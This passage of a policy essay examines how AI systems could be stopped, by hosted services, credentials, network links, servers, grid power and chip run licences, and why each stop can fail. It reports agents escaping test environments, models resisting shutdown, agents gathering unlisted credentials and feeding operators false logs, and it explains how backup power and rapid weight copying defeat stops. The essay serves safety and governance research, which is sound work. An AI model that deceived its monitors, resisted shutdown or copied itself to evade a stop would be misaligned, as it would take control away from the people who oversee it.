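Half an hour is a long time for software, however. An agent that acts once every two seconds takes 900 actions in that time, and 700 such agents take 630,000. The half-hour also starts at the alert, so it excludes any time the activity went unnoticed before then. Engineers may also clear an alert that they should have acted on. If the people who saw the flag on 27 June believed it was harmless, the evaluation would have continued under the 30-minute rule.

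An automatic shutdown would cut the time needed to decide to seconds, but it would also stop the system for every false alert, which does little harm in a test environment but could do a great deal in a hospital.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well the procedure works. OpenAI did not include a log of the hack with its letter, an omission Casar called "deeply concerning", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. The Next Web describes the letter as a partial answer to 23 questions. Even if the procedure works well, it is not a veto, because everyone who decides works for OpenAI.

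### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems, if anything did

These cases are recent and prominent, and may be unusual. For a wider view, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, he set aside 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, the models read the database's summary and up to eight reports, then answered questions Perez had fixed in advance: whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

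Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. He did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. For example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counted the incident as one without a stop.

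Companies and other private institutions made 76 of the 241 stops by withdrawing or suspending the system. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system, which most people would call a kill switch.

Where nothing stopped the system, somebody could have used an existing means of stopping it in 340 cases. In the other 632, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that something was missing. Usually this was legal or institutional authority, although the pattern reverses for physical harm:

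| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

A veto is meant chiefly for agentic systems, which pursue an objective over many steps with little supervision. These resemble the bottom row, with the technical means missing in 30 cases and the authority in five. But 15 of those 30 cases involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so they provide very little evidence about the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face. Resistance to being stopped appears in just two of the 1,213 incidents. In 2022 a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political fixation into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct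 it.

The 80 per cent figure does not measure how often stops fail. The database collects things that went wrong, and when an engineer shuts down a misbehaving system before it hurts anyone, the news is unlikely to report it. Half of the incidents also date from 2024 or earlier, before the most capable agents existed.

The classification is uncertain too. The two models agreed in 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. After allowing for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, though Perez notes that this measure tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. He settled some disagreements himself and the rest by rules fixed beforehand, which counted the remaining doubtful cases against his own thesis. The models could also be wrong when they agreed. Perez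 re-examined 24 such incidents, chosen from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the answer in five.

The finding about missing authority depends heavily on one rule. Perez had the models treat harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. When he reverses the 78 cases in which this rule settled a disagreement, the share of missing authority falls from 80 per cent to between 68 and 77 per cent. But the rule also appears in both models' reasoning in 249 of the 506 legal cases, and counting all of those as technical gaps would lower the share to 41 per cent. The finding for physical harm depends less on the rule, since few deepfakes injure anyone physically.

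Stops were more common with more autonomous systems, rising from 18 per cent of incidents with ordinary tools to 32 per cent with agentic systems. Perez can't tell whether this reflects greater wariness or greater danger, and he warns that the models were least reliable at judging autonomy.

### Six ways for a stop to fail

Perez also describes six scenarios, drawn from the literature and from documented incidents.

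| Scenario | What happens | Why the stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidated portfolio | A financial agent sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations | Completed trades are slow and costly to unwind |
| Kitchen fire | An agent lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is present | The child has no account, and the oven has no manual stop |
| Desalination plant | An agent diverts electricity to its own computing, and a country loses most of its drinking water | Halting the agent does not restart the plants |
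| Dual-use catastrophe | A system with its own objective exploits another model's dangerous abilities | Evidence may grow scarcer as the stakes rise, and the system may resist |
| Drifting assistant | A widely used assistant strays from its task one reasonable step at a time | No single step justifies a stop |
| Unstable approach | A pilot continues a bad landing approach instead of going around | Nobody takes the decision that the rules require |

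In the portfolio case the stop comes too late, and a faster regulator would hardly help, because the trades take seconds. In the desalination case a stop could satisfy the condition for the agent and still leave people without water for days. Something similar happened without AI in September 2026, when a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

Drift might be easier to catch than it appears. Perez cites an experiment by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a simple monitor detected about 95 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. If each step took ten seconds, that would give 37 seconds' warning, which is enough for an automatic pause but too little for a minister to order one.

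The unstable approach is the most discouraging case, because pilots are trained professionals with a clear rule and a manoeuvre they have practised, yet they make the required go-around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore. Reminders may help in simpler settings. After the death on the escalator in Somerville, the transit authority ran a campaign urging riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, compared with twenty the first time, though one rescue does not prove that the campaign worked.

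### Why a costly stop may never be ordered

Pilots have some reason to hesitate, since going around costs fuel and time. An official deciding whether to shut down a model that millions of people use has a much stronger one. A simple rule is to order the stop only if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of serious harm if the system keeps running, L is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of stopping. If the stop has only a probability q of arriving in time, the rule becomes p × q × L > C. The official should therefore act only when p exceeds C / (q × L).

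Suppose that the harm would cost $500 billion and that the stop would last a week. These figures are invented to show how the threshold moves as people come to depend on the system:

| How people use the system | Cost of a week's stop | Threshold if the stop is sure to be in time | Threshold if it has a one-in-two chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a convenience | $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| In most businesses | $25 billion | 5% | 10% |
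| In hospitals, banks and power grids | $300 billion | 60% | No probability is high enough |

The official has the same right to order a stop in every row. In the first row, a faint but credible suspicion is enough to justify using it. In the last, the official should leave the system running even when harm is more likely than not, and there is no point in ordering a stop that may well come too late.

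Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects this kind of dependence to grow as AI enters the economy, the armed forces and daily life, and considers it difficult to reverse. He says investors are already building data centres on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving, and that the companies will lobby against restraint. He thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh the immediate harm from stopping, but he doesn't estimate either.

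A system capable enough to run hospitals and power grids could presumably also do more damage, so the table should not hold L fixed while C rises. If the potential harm grew to $150 trillion, a three-hundredfold rise matching that in the cost, the threshold in the last row would return to 0.2 per cent. Anyone who counts human extinction as a possible outcome will put L higher still.

This deals with the arithmetic better than with the practical worry. Within hours, an official can see the damage done by closing a hospital's systems, but p and L are estimates that experts dispute. If the stop succeeds, the harm it was meant to prevent never happens, and the official may have trouble proving that it would have. An elected government could easily give too much weight to the damage from stopping and too little to the danger, and so act later than the rule recommends.

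Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows in advance how widely chips can spread before control becomes impossible, or what a system will be able to do once it is trained. Governments may discover only afterwards that they have crossed a threshold. He therefore recommends early, fairly cheap measures that keep a later stop possible, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do. This advice seems to fit the rule above, since such measures cost far less than a stop and can raise q.

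Stopping a training run costs less than stopping a service in use, because users such as hospitals keep the model they already have. For this reason, Barnett would let existing models keep running, provided none is catastrophically dangerous. Short pauses also cost less. If cost is proportional to time, a half-hour pause would cost about $900 million in the last row instead of $300 billion, and the threshold would fall from 60 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. But some costs, such as restarting a hospital's systems, are the same however brief the pause.

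### Stopping in stages, with something to fall back on

An abrupt stop can do damage that a slower one avoids. A refinery holds material that is under pressure, very hot or in mid-reaction, and cutting the power without allowing for that can cause the explosion or toxic release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. They also have several layers of protection: alarms that prompt operators to act, an automatic system that closes valves when a measurement crosses a limit, and finally relief valves and physical containment. Machinery standards similarly distinguish removing power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

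Agentic AI has the same problem, because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent to other systems. But an orderly shutdown takes time, which counts towards the timeliness condition. If the shutdown takes 40 minutes and serious harm is 20 minutes away, the operator has to do something quicker first. One reasonable sequence is to block new actions immediately, then finish or reverse the pending ones, and remove power last. Cutting the power first has drawbacks, including the possible loss of the logs.

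A stop can also fail after it has taken effect. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed, and nothing was left running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Canadian regulators responded with rules on securing stopped trains.

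Refineries also have a partial remedy for slow decisions. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the operator in charge of a unit order one. A similar rule for AI companies would let a junior engineer who understands an alert take it straight to someone with authority to act.

Perez proposes fallbacks for cases in which a stop fails or causes harm. Hospitals, banks and utilities would be required to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Existing continuity rules don't require them to be able to do this without AI. In the table above, a fallback that cut the cost of a week's stop from $300 billion to $25 billion would lower the threshold from 60 per cent to 5 per cent. Regulators would need a similar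 plan so that they could keep working without the system they were shutting down.

Perez also proposes lengthening the time to harm by legally requiring a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect for certain actions. A transfer could be held before settlement, for example, or a deleted file kept recoverable. A one-hour hold on large transfers would give the investor in the portfolio scenario an hour to act, which no switch could provide. Since most of the delayed transfers would be legitimate, Perez would limit the requirement to actions dangerous enough to justify the wait. He also wants equipment under an agent's control to have a manual stop that anyone present can use, which would address the kitchen fire scenario.

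These measures fit Sienicki and Sienicki's argument that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself amount to a permanent loss of human control, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. A hospital keeps those means if its staff still know how to work without the model, but if it dismissed the necessary staff years ago, it may not be able to rebuild that ability during an emergency.

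### Stops that should not have happened

A wrongful stop can also do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked it, objecting that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the order with another to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites one study's estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs, though the effects of the moratorium are hard to separate from those of the spill.

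Other wrongful stops are deliberate. The British train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. An AI agent can be even easier to abuse. Perez cites an agent that erased its own files, handed over its administrator rights and switched itself off because a stranger posing as its owner told it to. An operator therefore has to authenticate a stop order before obeying it, which delays the stop.

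Safeguards against wrongful stops can also get in the way of justified ones. On modern British trains, pulling the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop, so that passengers aren't stranded in a tunnel. But when a London Underground carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response. The doors stayed shut, and about thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that their signal had been received. A government that orders an AI system stopped would likewise need confirmation that the operator had received the order, or it might resort to a cruder measure while the operator was already complying.

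Aviation regulators have found a workable way to ground aircraft first and investigate afterwards. In March 2019 China, the European Union and the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of one another, on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause of its two crashes. The US order set no date for the aircraft to return. Airlines could fly it again once they had completed the corrective work the regulator specified, whether or not the accident investigation had finished.

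Perez wants emergency orders against AI systems to follow a similar pattern, but with a time limit. Each order would state its reasons, set the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the operator has met them. It would lapse after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was still necessary. The time limit reduces the harm from a mistaken order, so officials might be more willing to act on incomplete evidence. It would also let a dangerous system restart if the authority missed the renewal deadline.

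## Where a stop can act, from the model to the power supply

An official who orders a stop still needs someone to carry it out on particular equipment. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a means of stopping, and they note that the owner may not be the AI system's developer. It could be a cloud provider, a network carrier or an electricity utility. Most of these owners can act narrowly or broadly. At a data centre, for example, someone can disconnect a single chip or the whole building. The broader action is less likely to miss the dangerous system, but it disrupts more activity that is harmless.

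How broad a stop has to be depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company may only need to block an internet address or withdraw access. If an agent has escaped its test environment without the company noticing, several owners may have to take broader steps together. Before giving the order, the official has to find out where the incident originates, which step would halt it with the least disruption, and how to reach the person who can take that step. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took four days just to find out where it originated.

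The table below goes outward from the model to the electricity supply. The times are rough and don't include the time it takes to decide on a stop.

| Where the stop acts | Who controls it | How fast it works | What else it stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own compliance | Nobody directly, once training is over | At once, if the model complies | Nothing | Everything, if it doesn't |
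| Hosted service | The developer or the company hosting the model | Minutes | Every customer's use of the model | Copies on other companies' machines |
| Accounts and credentials | The developer, the cloud provider and everyone who issued a credential | Seconds for each known credential | Legitimate work under the same account | Access through credentials nobody has listed |
| Network links | The data-centre operator, or carriers if it refuses | Minutes at one site, longer across many carriers | Other services that use the same links | Computation inside the building |
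| Servers | The data-centre operator | Minutes with its help, otherwise as long as a court takes | Other customers on the same equipment | Copies at other sites |
| Grid power | The utility or grid operator | Seconds to open a breaker, perhaps days until backup fuel runs out | Anything on the same supply that has no backup | Servers on batteries and generators |

### Whether a model would let itself be stopped

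The least disruptive stop would be an instruction that the AI system obeys. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed that a machine could have a reason to obey it. In their model, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot is built to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is.

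Suppose that the robot gives the action a probability of 0.6 of being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 of being worth −20. The human knows which it is. The robot's three options then have these expected values:

Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

Switching off: 0

Deferring to a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, deferring to a faultless human has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. Choosing the better of acting and switching off without deferring has an expected value of max(E[U], 0), which is never larger.

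The advantage comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. If the robot were 99 per cent sure the action was good, acting would be worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9, so it would gain only 0.2 by deferring.

People also make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring in the original example is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is negative when e is above about 0.43, and the robot then does better to switch itself off than to ask. Few overseers would be that unreliable, and a robot that switches itself off does no damage. The confident robot is more worrying, because deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e and it does better to act without asking once the human is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. The keyholders in the earlier voting example, who each missed one real emergency in five, would not be reliable enough.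 The case for deference is weakest when a system is confident and its overseers are fallible, which may be the normal situation with a very capable system. The case also assumes that the designers made the robot serve the human's interests, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that in a trained model.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley drops that assumption in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He asks whether an agent can shut down when someone presses a button, make no attempt to prevent or cause the press, and still pursue its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. For example, an agent that ranks every pair of outcomes has a reason to prevent the press if it prefers to continue, and a reason to cause it if it prefers to shut down.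 An exact tie would remove both reasons, but a slight improvement to either outcome breaks the tie. Patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that cares about distant results will give up more now to secure them. Thornley suggests training agents to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, so that they have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one even when one of them becomes slightly more attractive. This answers the theorems, but a developer would still have to show that training had produced such preferences.

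Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving the system the primary goal of being shut down. Its developers would place it inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, with a shutdown button between the inner and the outer one. The inner sandbox would be weak enough that a system with any worrying capability could escape it and press the button. A less capable system couldn't reach the button and would work on its secondary goal, the task people want done. Conitzer acknowledges that the system might make drastic changes to the world to be sure of shutting down, or that people might come to depend on it before it found a way out. Developers might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and starting again. Even if the proposal worked, it would be a failsafe and not a veto, because the system's own capability would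 trigger the shutdown and no one outside the company would have a say.

Some models have already resisted being switched off, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. A veto should therefore rest on equipment and people outside the model, so that it works whatever objective the model pursues. Training models to defer is still worthwhile because it should reduce the need for more disruptive stops. But inspectors could hardly certify that a model would comply. Conitzer notes that training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective but stops doing so in conditions its developers did not evaluate.

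### Services, accounts and network links

A company that hosts a model can stop answering requests, which is how Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. This needs no special hardware, and the company can restore the service later. The method works less well on an agent whose software is spread over many machines. Axios says powerful systems run this way, so there is "no single plug to pull". It also says companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI's new response system includes an AI monitor that watches its agents' reasoning. This might help catch an agent early, but it makes the stop depend partly on another AI system's judgement.

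*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), orders the responses to an out-of-control AI in six steps, from detection to disconnection from the electrical grid. It puts disconnection last because it is the least precise and most costly response. The third step, shutting down the model, fails if copies are already running on infrastructure the developer does not control.

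A stop can also act one level lower, on the accounts and credentials an agent uses. Revoking them leaves the model running but keeps it from using other people's systems, and disrupts few other users. However, someone has to know which credentials to revoke, and Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts that their operators did not know about.

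A stop is also less likely to succeed when more organisations have to carry it out. Suppose that an agent has access to the systems of 300 organisations, and that each has a 99 per cent chance of shutting it out within an hour. If they act independently, the probability that all 300 succeed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A cloud provider that can close the account the agent runs from is therefore more useful in an emergency than 300 organisations acting separately.

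An operator can instead disconnect the data centre from outside networks. This stops an agent there from attacking other systems or sending its weights elsewhere, and it preserves the logs and machines for investigators. But it would do little to stop a training run, because the chips doing the training are connected to one another inside the building and can continue without the internet.

If the operator refuses, officials would have to compel other companies to cut the links. Colgan and colleagues list transit providers (which carry traffic between networks), internet exchanges (where networks meet) and the colocation operator (which rents out space in the data centre). Officials would have to reach all of them, because the agent could continue if even one path stayed open. The legal powers to do this are ill-suited, untested or both. These difficulties are a good reason to put the network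 cut-off at the site itself and give somebody there a clear duty to use it.

### The servers

Shutting down the servers stops both training and inference, whatever the model's objectives are. The data-centre operator usually controls the servers, so it is at least as important to a veto as the developer. Barnett and colleagues give their top grade for readiness to monitoring or restricting activity at the data-centre level. Their examples include kill switches for chips and limits on the connections between chips. Limiting those connections could stop large training runs without cutting off customers, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while each copy of a model can serve customers from a few chips. They give their lowest grade to doing the same job with special features built into the chips, such as run licences.

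An operator may be unwilling to act, impossible to reach or compromised. A court order could overcome unwillingness but would take time. Colgan and colleagues also warn that an agent might compromise the computer systems that would carry a shutdown order, or feed its operators false monitoring data so that nobody realises a stop is needed. A control room is therefore a poor place for a veto if it can shut down the servers only over a network they share with the agent. Opening a breaker by hand is slower but much harder for software to obstruct, though an agent might still deceive the person who has to do it.

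Shutting down whole servers also affects whoever shares them. If a developer has a building to itself, a stop mostly affects that developer. In a colocation data centre, the neighbouring racks may belong to a bank or a hospital, and the operator can spare them only if it knows which equipment serves which customer. Shared sites matter because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the places that could run a dangerous system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

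### Why cutting the grid supply may stop nothing

Data centres contain equipment that keeps the computers running when grid power fails, which would hinder a veto holder trying to stop them by cutting that power. An engineer who designs such equipment explains in Power Magazine that a switch operates within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current, or less than a sixtieth of a second in North America. Batteries then supply power while the generators receive a signal to start, and the facility continues computing without losing a transaction. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* adds that some of Nvidia's newest server hardware contains capacitors, which store a small amount of electricity and respond within milliseconds.

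Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centres in the United States, has had several such events.

The largest event was on 22 July 2026. A conductor on a high-voltage line pulled free of its fitting, apparently because of badly tightened bolts, and automatic protection took the line out of service. Data centres across the region switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused more data centres to disconnect. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, says it lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand, nearly 4 per cent of the total. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that the data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes. PJM had seen two smaller events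 of about 1,500 megawatts each, in July 2024 and February 2025, and 60 data centres disconnected together in one event of that size, according to Inside Climate News' *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*.

These data centres' own protective equipment responded to a disturbance that PJM thinks it should have ridden out. Nobody had cut their power. The events are good evidence that backup systems take over quickly, but weak evidence of how long they last. When a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025, the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's newsletter *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which relies on Virginia's environment agency. A government that cut the same supply in an emergency might have waited just as long for the servers to stop, unless it also blocked fuel deliveries or sent someone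 to shut down the generators.

A few data centres hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that Occam Edge is tracking 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, whose main power supply is on site. A utility could cut little or no power to them. Stopping the gas might not shut them down either. When the turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July, the site ran on diesel generators.

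A sudden disconnection can also affect other grid users. When a large load disappears, frequency and voltage rise until operators reduce generation, and an extreme rise could damage equipment. In July, PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, without significant effects on reliability. That suggests the grid could withstand a deliberate disconnection of similar size, although the utility would be wise to practise it with the grid operator first.

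Some operators already let a utility reduce their supply. OpenAI has agreed that Georgia Power may cut delivery to a planned campus by up to 1,000 of its eventual 3,200 megawatts when demand is high, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *OpenAI hledá využití pro kontroverzní datacentra, chce z nich dělat ochránce domácností*. The remaining 2,200 megawatts would still run many chips, and the agreement serves the grid's needs, not AI safety. But it suggests that AI companies could accept some outside control over their electricity. A government could ask for a contract that covered the whole load and the backup supply.

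For a veto to work, the power cut-off has to be between the batteries and the servers, or act on every source of power at once. If it is between the grid and the batteries, the backup systems will keep the servers running. An inspector who examined only the substation would therefore learn very little about whether the servers would stop.

### Who could lawfully cut the power

The main finding of the Brown report, by Colgan and colleagues, is that under current law neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly cut the electricity to an AI system that had to be stopped. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules governing the grid do not account for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial facility, or for the possibility that something happening autonomously in one building could threaten people thousands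 of miles away.

Colgan and colleagues choose a moderate danger because officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard the law. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments from them. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted model or the hardware, so it cannot stop the agent. Revoking credentials does not work because nobody has a complete list of them. The hardware is in an identifiable building, so cutting the power looks like an obvious answer.

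Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. For example, the agent could be hard to locate physically, the servers could have backup power, and it could be unclear which laws apply and which institutions would act. They consider cutting the grid supply a weak backstop at best. If the companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. A court can order the operator to shut down the servers, which would avoid the problem of backup power, but Heatmap notes that an agent might copy itself elsewhere during the legal process.

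The federal government already has emergency authority over data centres' electricity, but its orders so far leave the servers running. On 18 May the Secretary of Energy issued an order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act that lets the grid operator PJM direct data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort, when rolling blackouts are imminent or under way, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). By July the Energy Department had given PJM six such authorisations since May and had issued a similar order for another grid operator, Southwest Power Pool (Spotlight PA, 2026). The orders show that officials can act quickly when the problem is familiar and their authority is clear. They also give data centres and grid operators practice at switching computing to backup power without interrupting it.

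A simpler problem is that authorities may not know whom to call. PJM notes that data centres are not registered with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Draft rules would register the owners and operators of computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts from a high-voltage connection. That would give officials a contact at most large training sites. It would help less in the Brown scenario, because the register would list the building's operator, not the firm renting space in it.

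Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry it out. This criticism applies well to the AI Kill Switch Act. The Act would probably not cover the mid-sized firm in their example, which is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from its agent, and an order to the developer would achieve little because the developer has no control over the agent. The criticism applies less well to the British amendment NC12, which dealt with equipment and exercises at the data centre.

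Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable adversarial system would try to make detection, credentials, the developer and the operator all fail together, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown. The layers' failures would then be correlated, like the votes of keyholders who all read the same briefing. If each of the four layers failed 10 per cent of the time and the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing together would be one in 10,000. An agent that can falsify the logs on which all four depend might raise that chance to nearly one in ten.

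### Copies and open weights

Every stop described so far acts at a particular place, so it can miss copies of the model running elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept this limit, writing that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Copying a model's weights is quick because the file is small by data-centre standards. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A link that carries ten billion bits a second would send that in about 13 minutes. Two copies could be made in the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its engineers to judge an alert, and more than 200 during two days on backup generators. If the operator limited the outgoing link to ten million bits a second, one copy would take more than nine days. Such a limit would be inconvenient for some legitimate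 work and wouldn't stop an employee from leaving with a portable drive, but it would leave much more time for a slow veto to take effect.

Someone who obtains a copy needs only a few chips to run it. If a catastrophically dangerous model existed, a government would therefore have to control even small clusters, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem either. A company could erase every copy it had and still be unable to prove this to anyone else, because making a hidden copy removes nothing that an inspector could notice was missing. Barnett thinks it may be infeasible for one state to verify to another that a model is gone. An inspector can confirm that certain servers have stopped, but can't rule out that the model is running somewhere else.

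A developer that openly releases a model's weights gives copies to anyone who wants them and cannot take them back. There is no hosted service to suspend and no complete list of users. Each person who runs the model controls the servers, so a veto over the original developer no longer affects that version. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A government can still prevent the next release, and Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to restricting the publication of high-risk models. They rate securing weights against theft as harder, and say it needs significant work. Models that run only on specified hardware, which would make a stolen copy much less useful, are still at the lowest level of readiness.

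A physical veto is strongest during training, before there are finished weights to copy. After that, a circuit breaker at the original site cannot stop any copy that has left the operator's control. The breaker could pass every inspection and still become less useful as copies spread.

### What would remain if every ordinary stop failed

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025, for the research organisation RAND) considers an AI system that has spread around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. It examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global shutdown of the internet, and the use of specialised AI tools against the rogue system. In principle, a government could attempt any of these quickly and without other countries' agreement.

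A global internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse and specialised AI tools are all unattractive substitutes for the earlier stops. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), an article about the paper, explains that the internet has too many cables and too much redundancy for a global shutdown to be feasible. It would be difficult to disable the servers that direct internet traffic before the AI took countermeasures. An electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics that people need as well as those running the AI. Specialised AI tools might do less damage, but a government would have to trust them with great freedom of action during a crisis that another AI system had caused.

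Inspectors also could not verify these measures every quarter, because a realistic test of a pulse or a global internet shutdown would cause much of the harm that officials would accept only in the worst emergency.

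## Chips that run only with permission

All the stops described so far require somebody to act on the equipment, by withdrawing a service, cutting a link or opening a breaker. If the order never arrives, the machines keep running. A run licence is a signed permission that expires, and the chip works only while its licence is valid, so an authority can stop the chip by declining to renew. This matters because, as Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

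### How a run licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that a chip maker could add to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. It works as follows:

1. The chip's owner reads out the chip's unique identity number and sends it to the authority. Email would do, so the owner can also license chips that have no internet connection.
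2. If the authority approves, it writes a short file that names the chip, gives the licence a serial number and sets how many clock cycles the chip may run. It signs the file with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. It also checks that the file names this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has recorded. It then records the new number so that the owner can't use the licence twice.
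4. The chip counts down the cycles as it runs. At zero it halts, and it does no more computation until it has another valid licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week.

The 2025 design builds the licensing into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" each control an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block generates a fresh random number, and the authority signs a licence valid only for that number. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas in most computer security a single success is enough. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

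In this design, the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. A breaker could therefore stop the chips immediately, and the authority could keep them off by refusing to sign the new licences they would need to run again. But an accidental power failure would also leave a site idle until it could reach the authority.

### What exists and what is only proposed

The best-known case for such chips is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS proposes putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware and any required licence were up to date. CNAS notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, for example, and Google uses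 them to check remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised. But manufacturers generally did not design the commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

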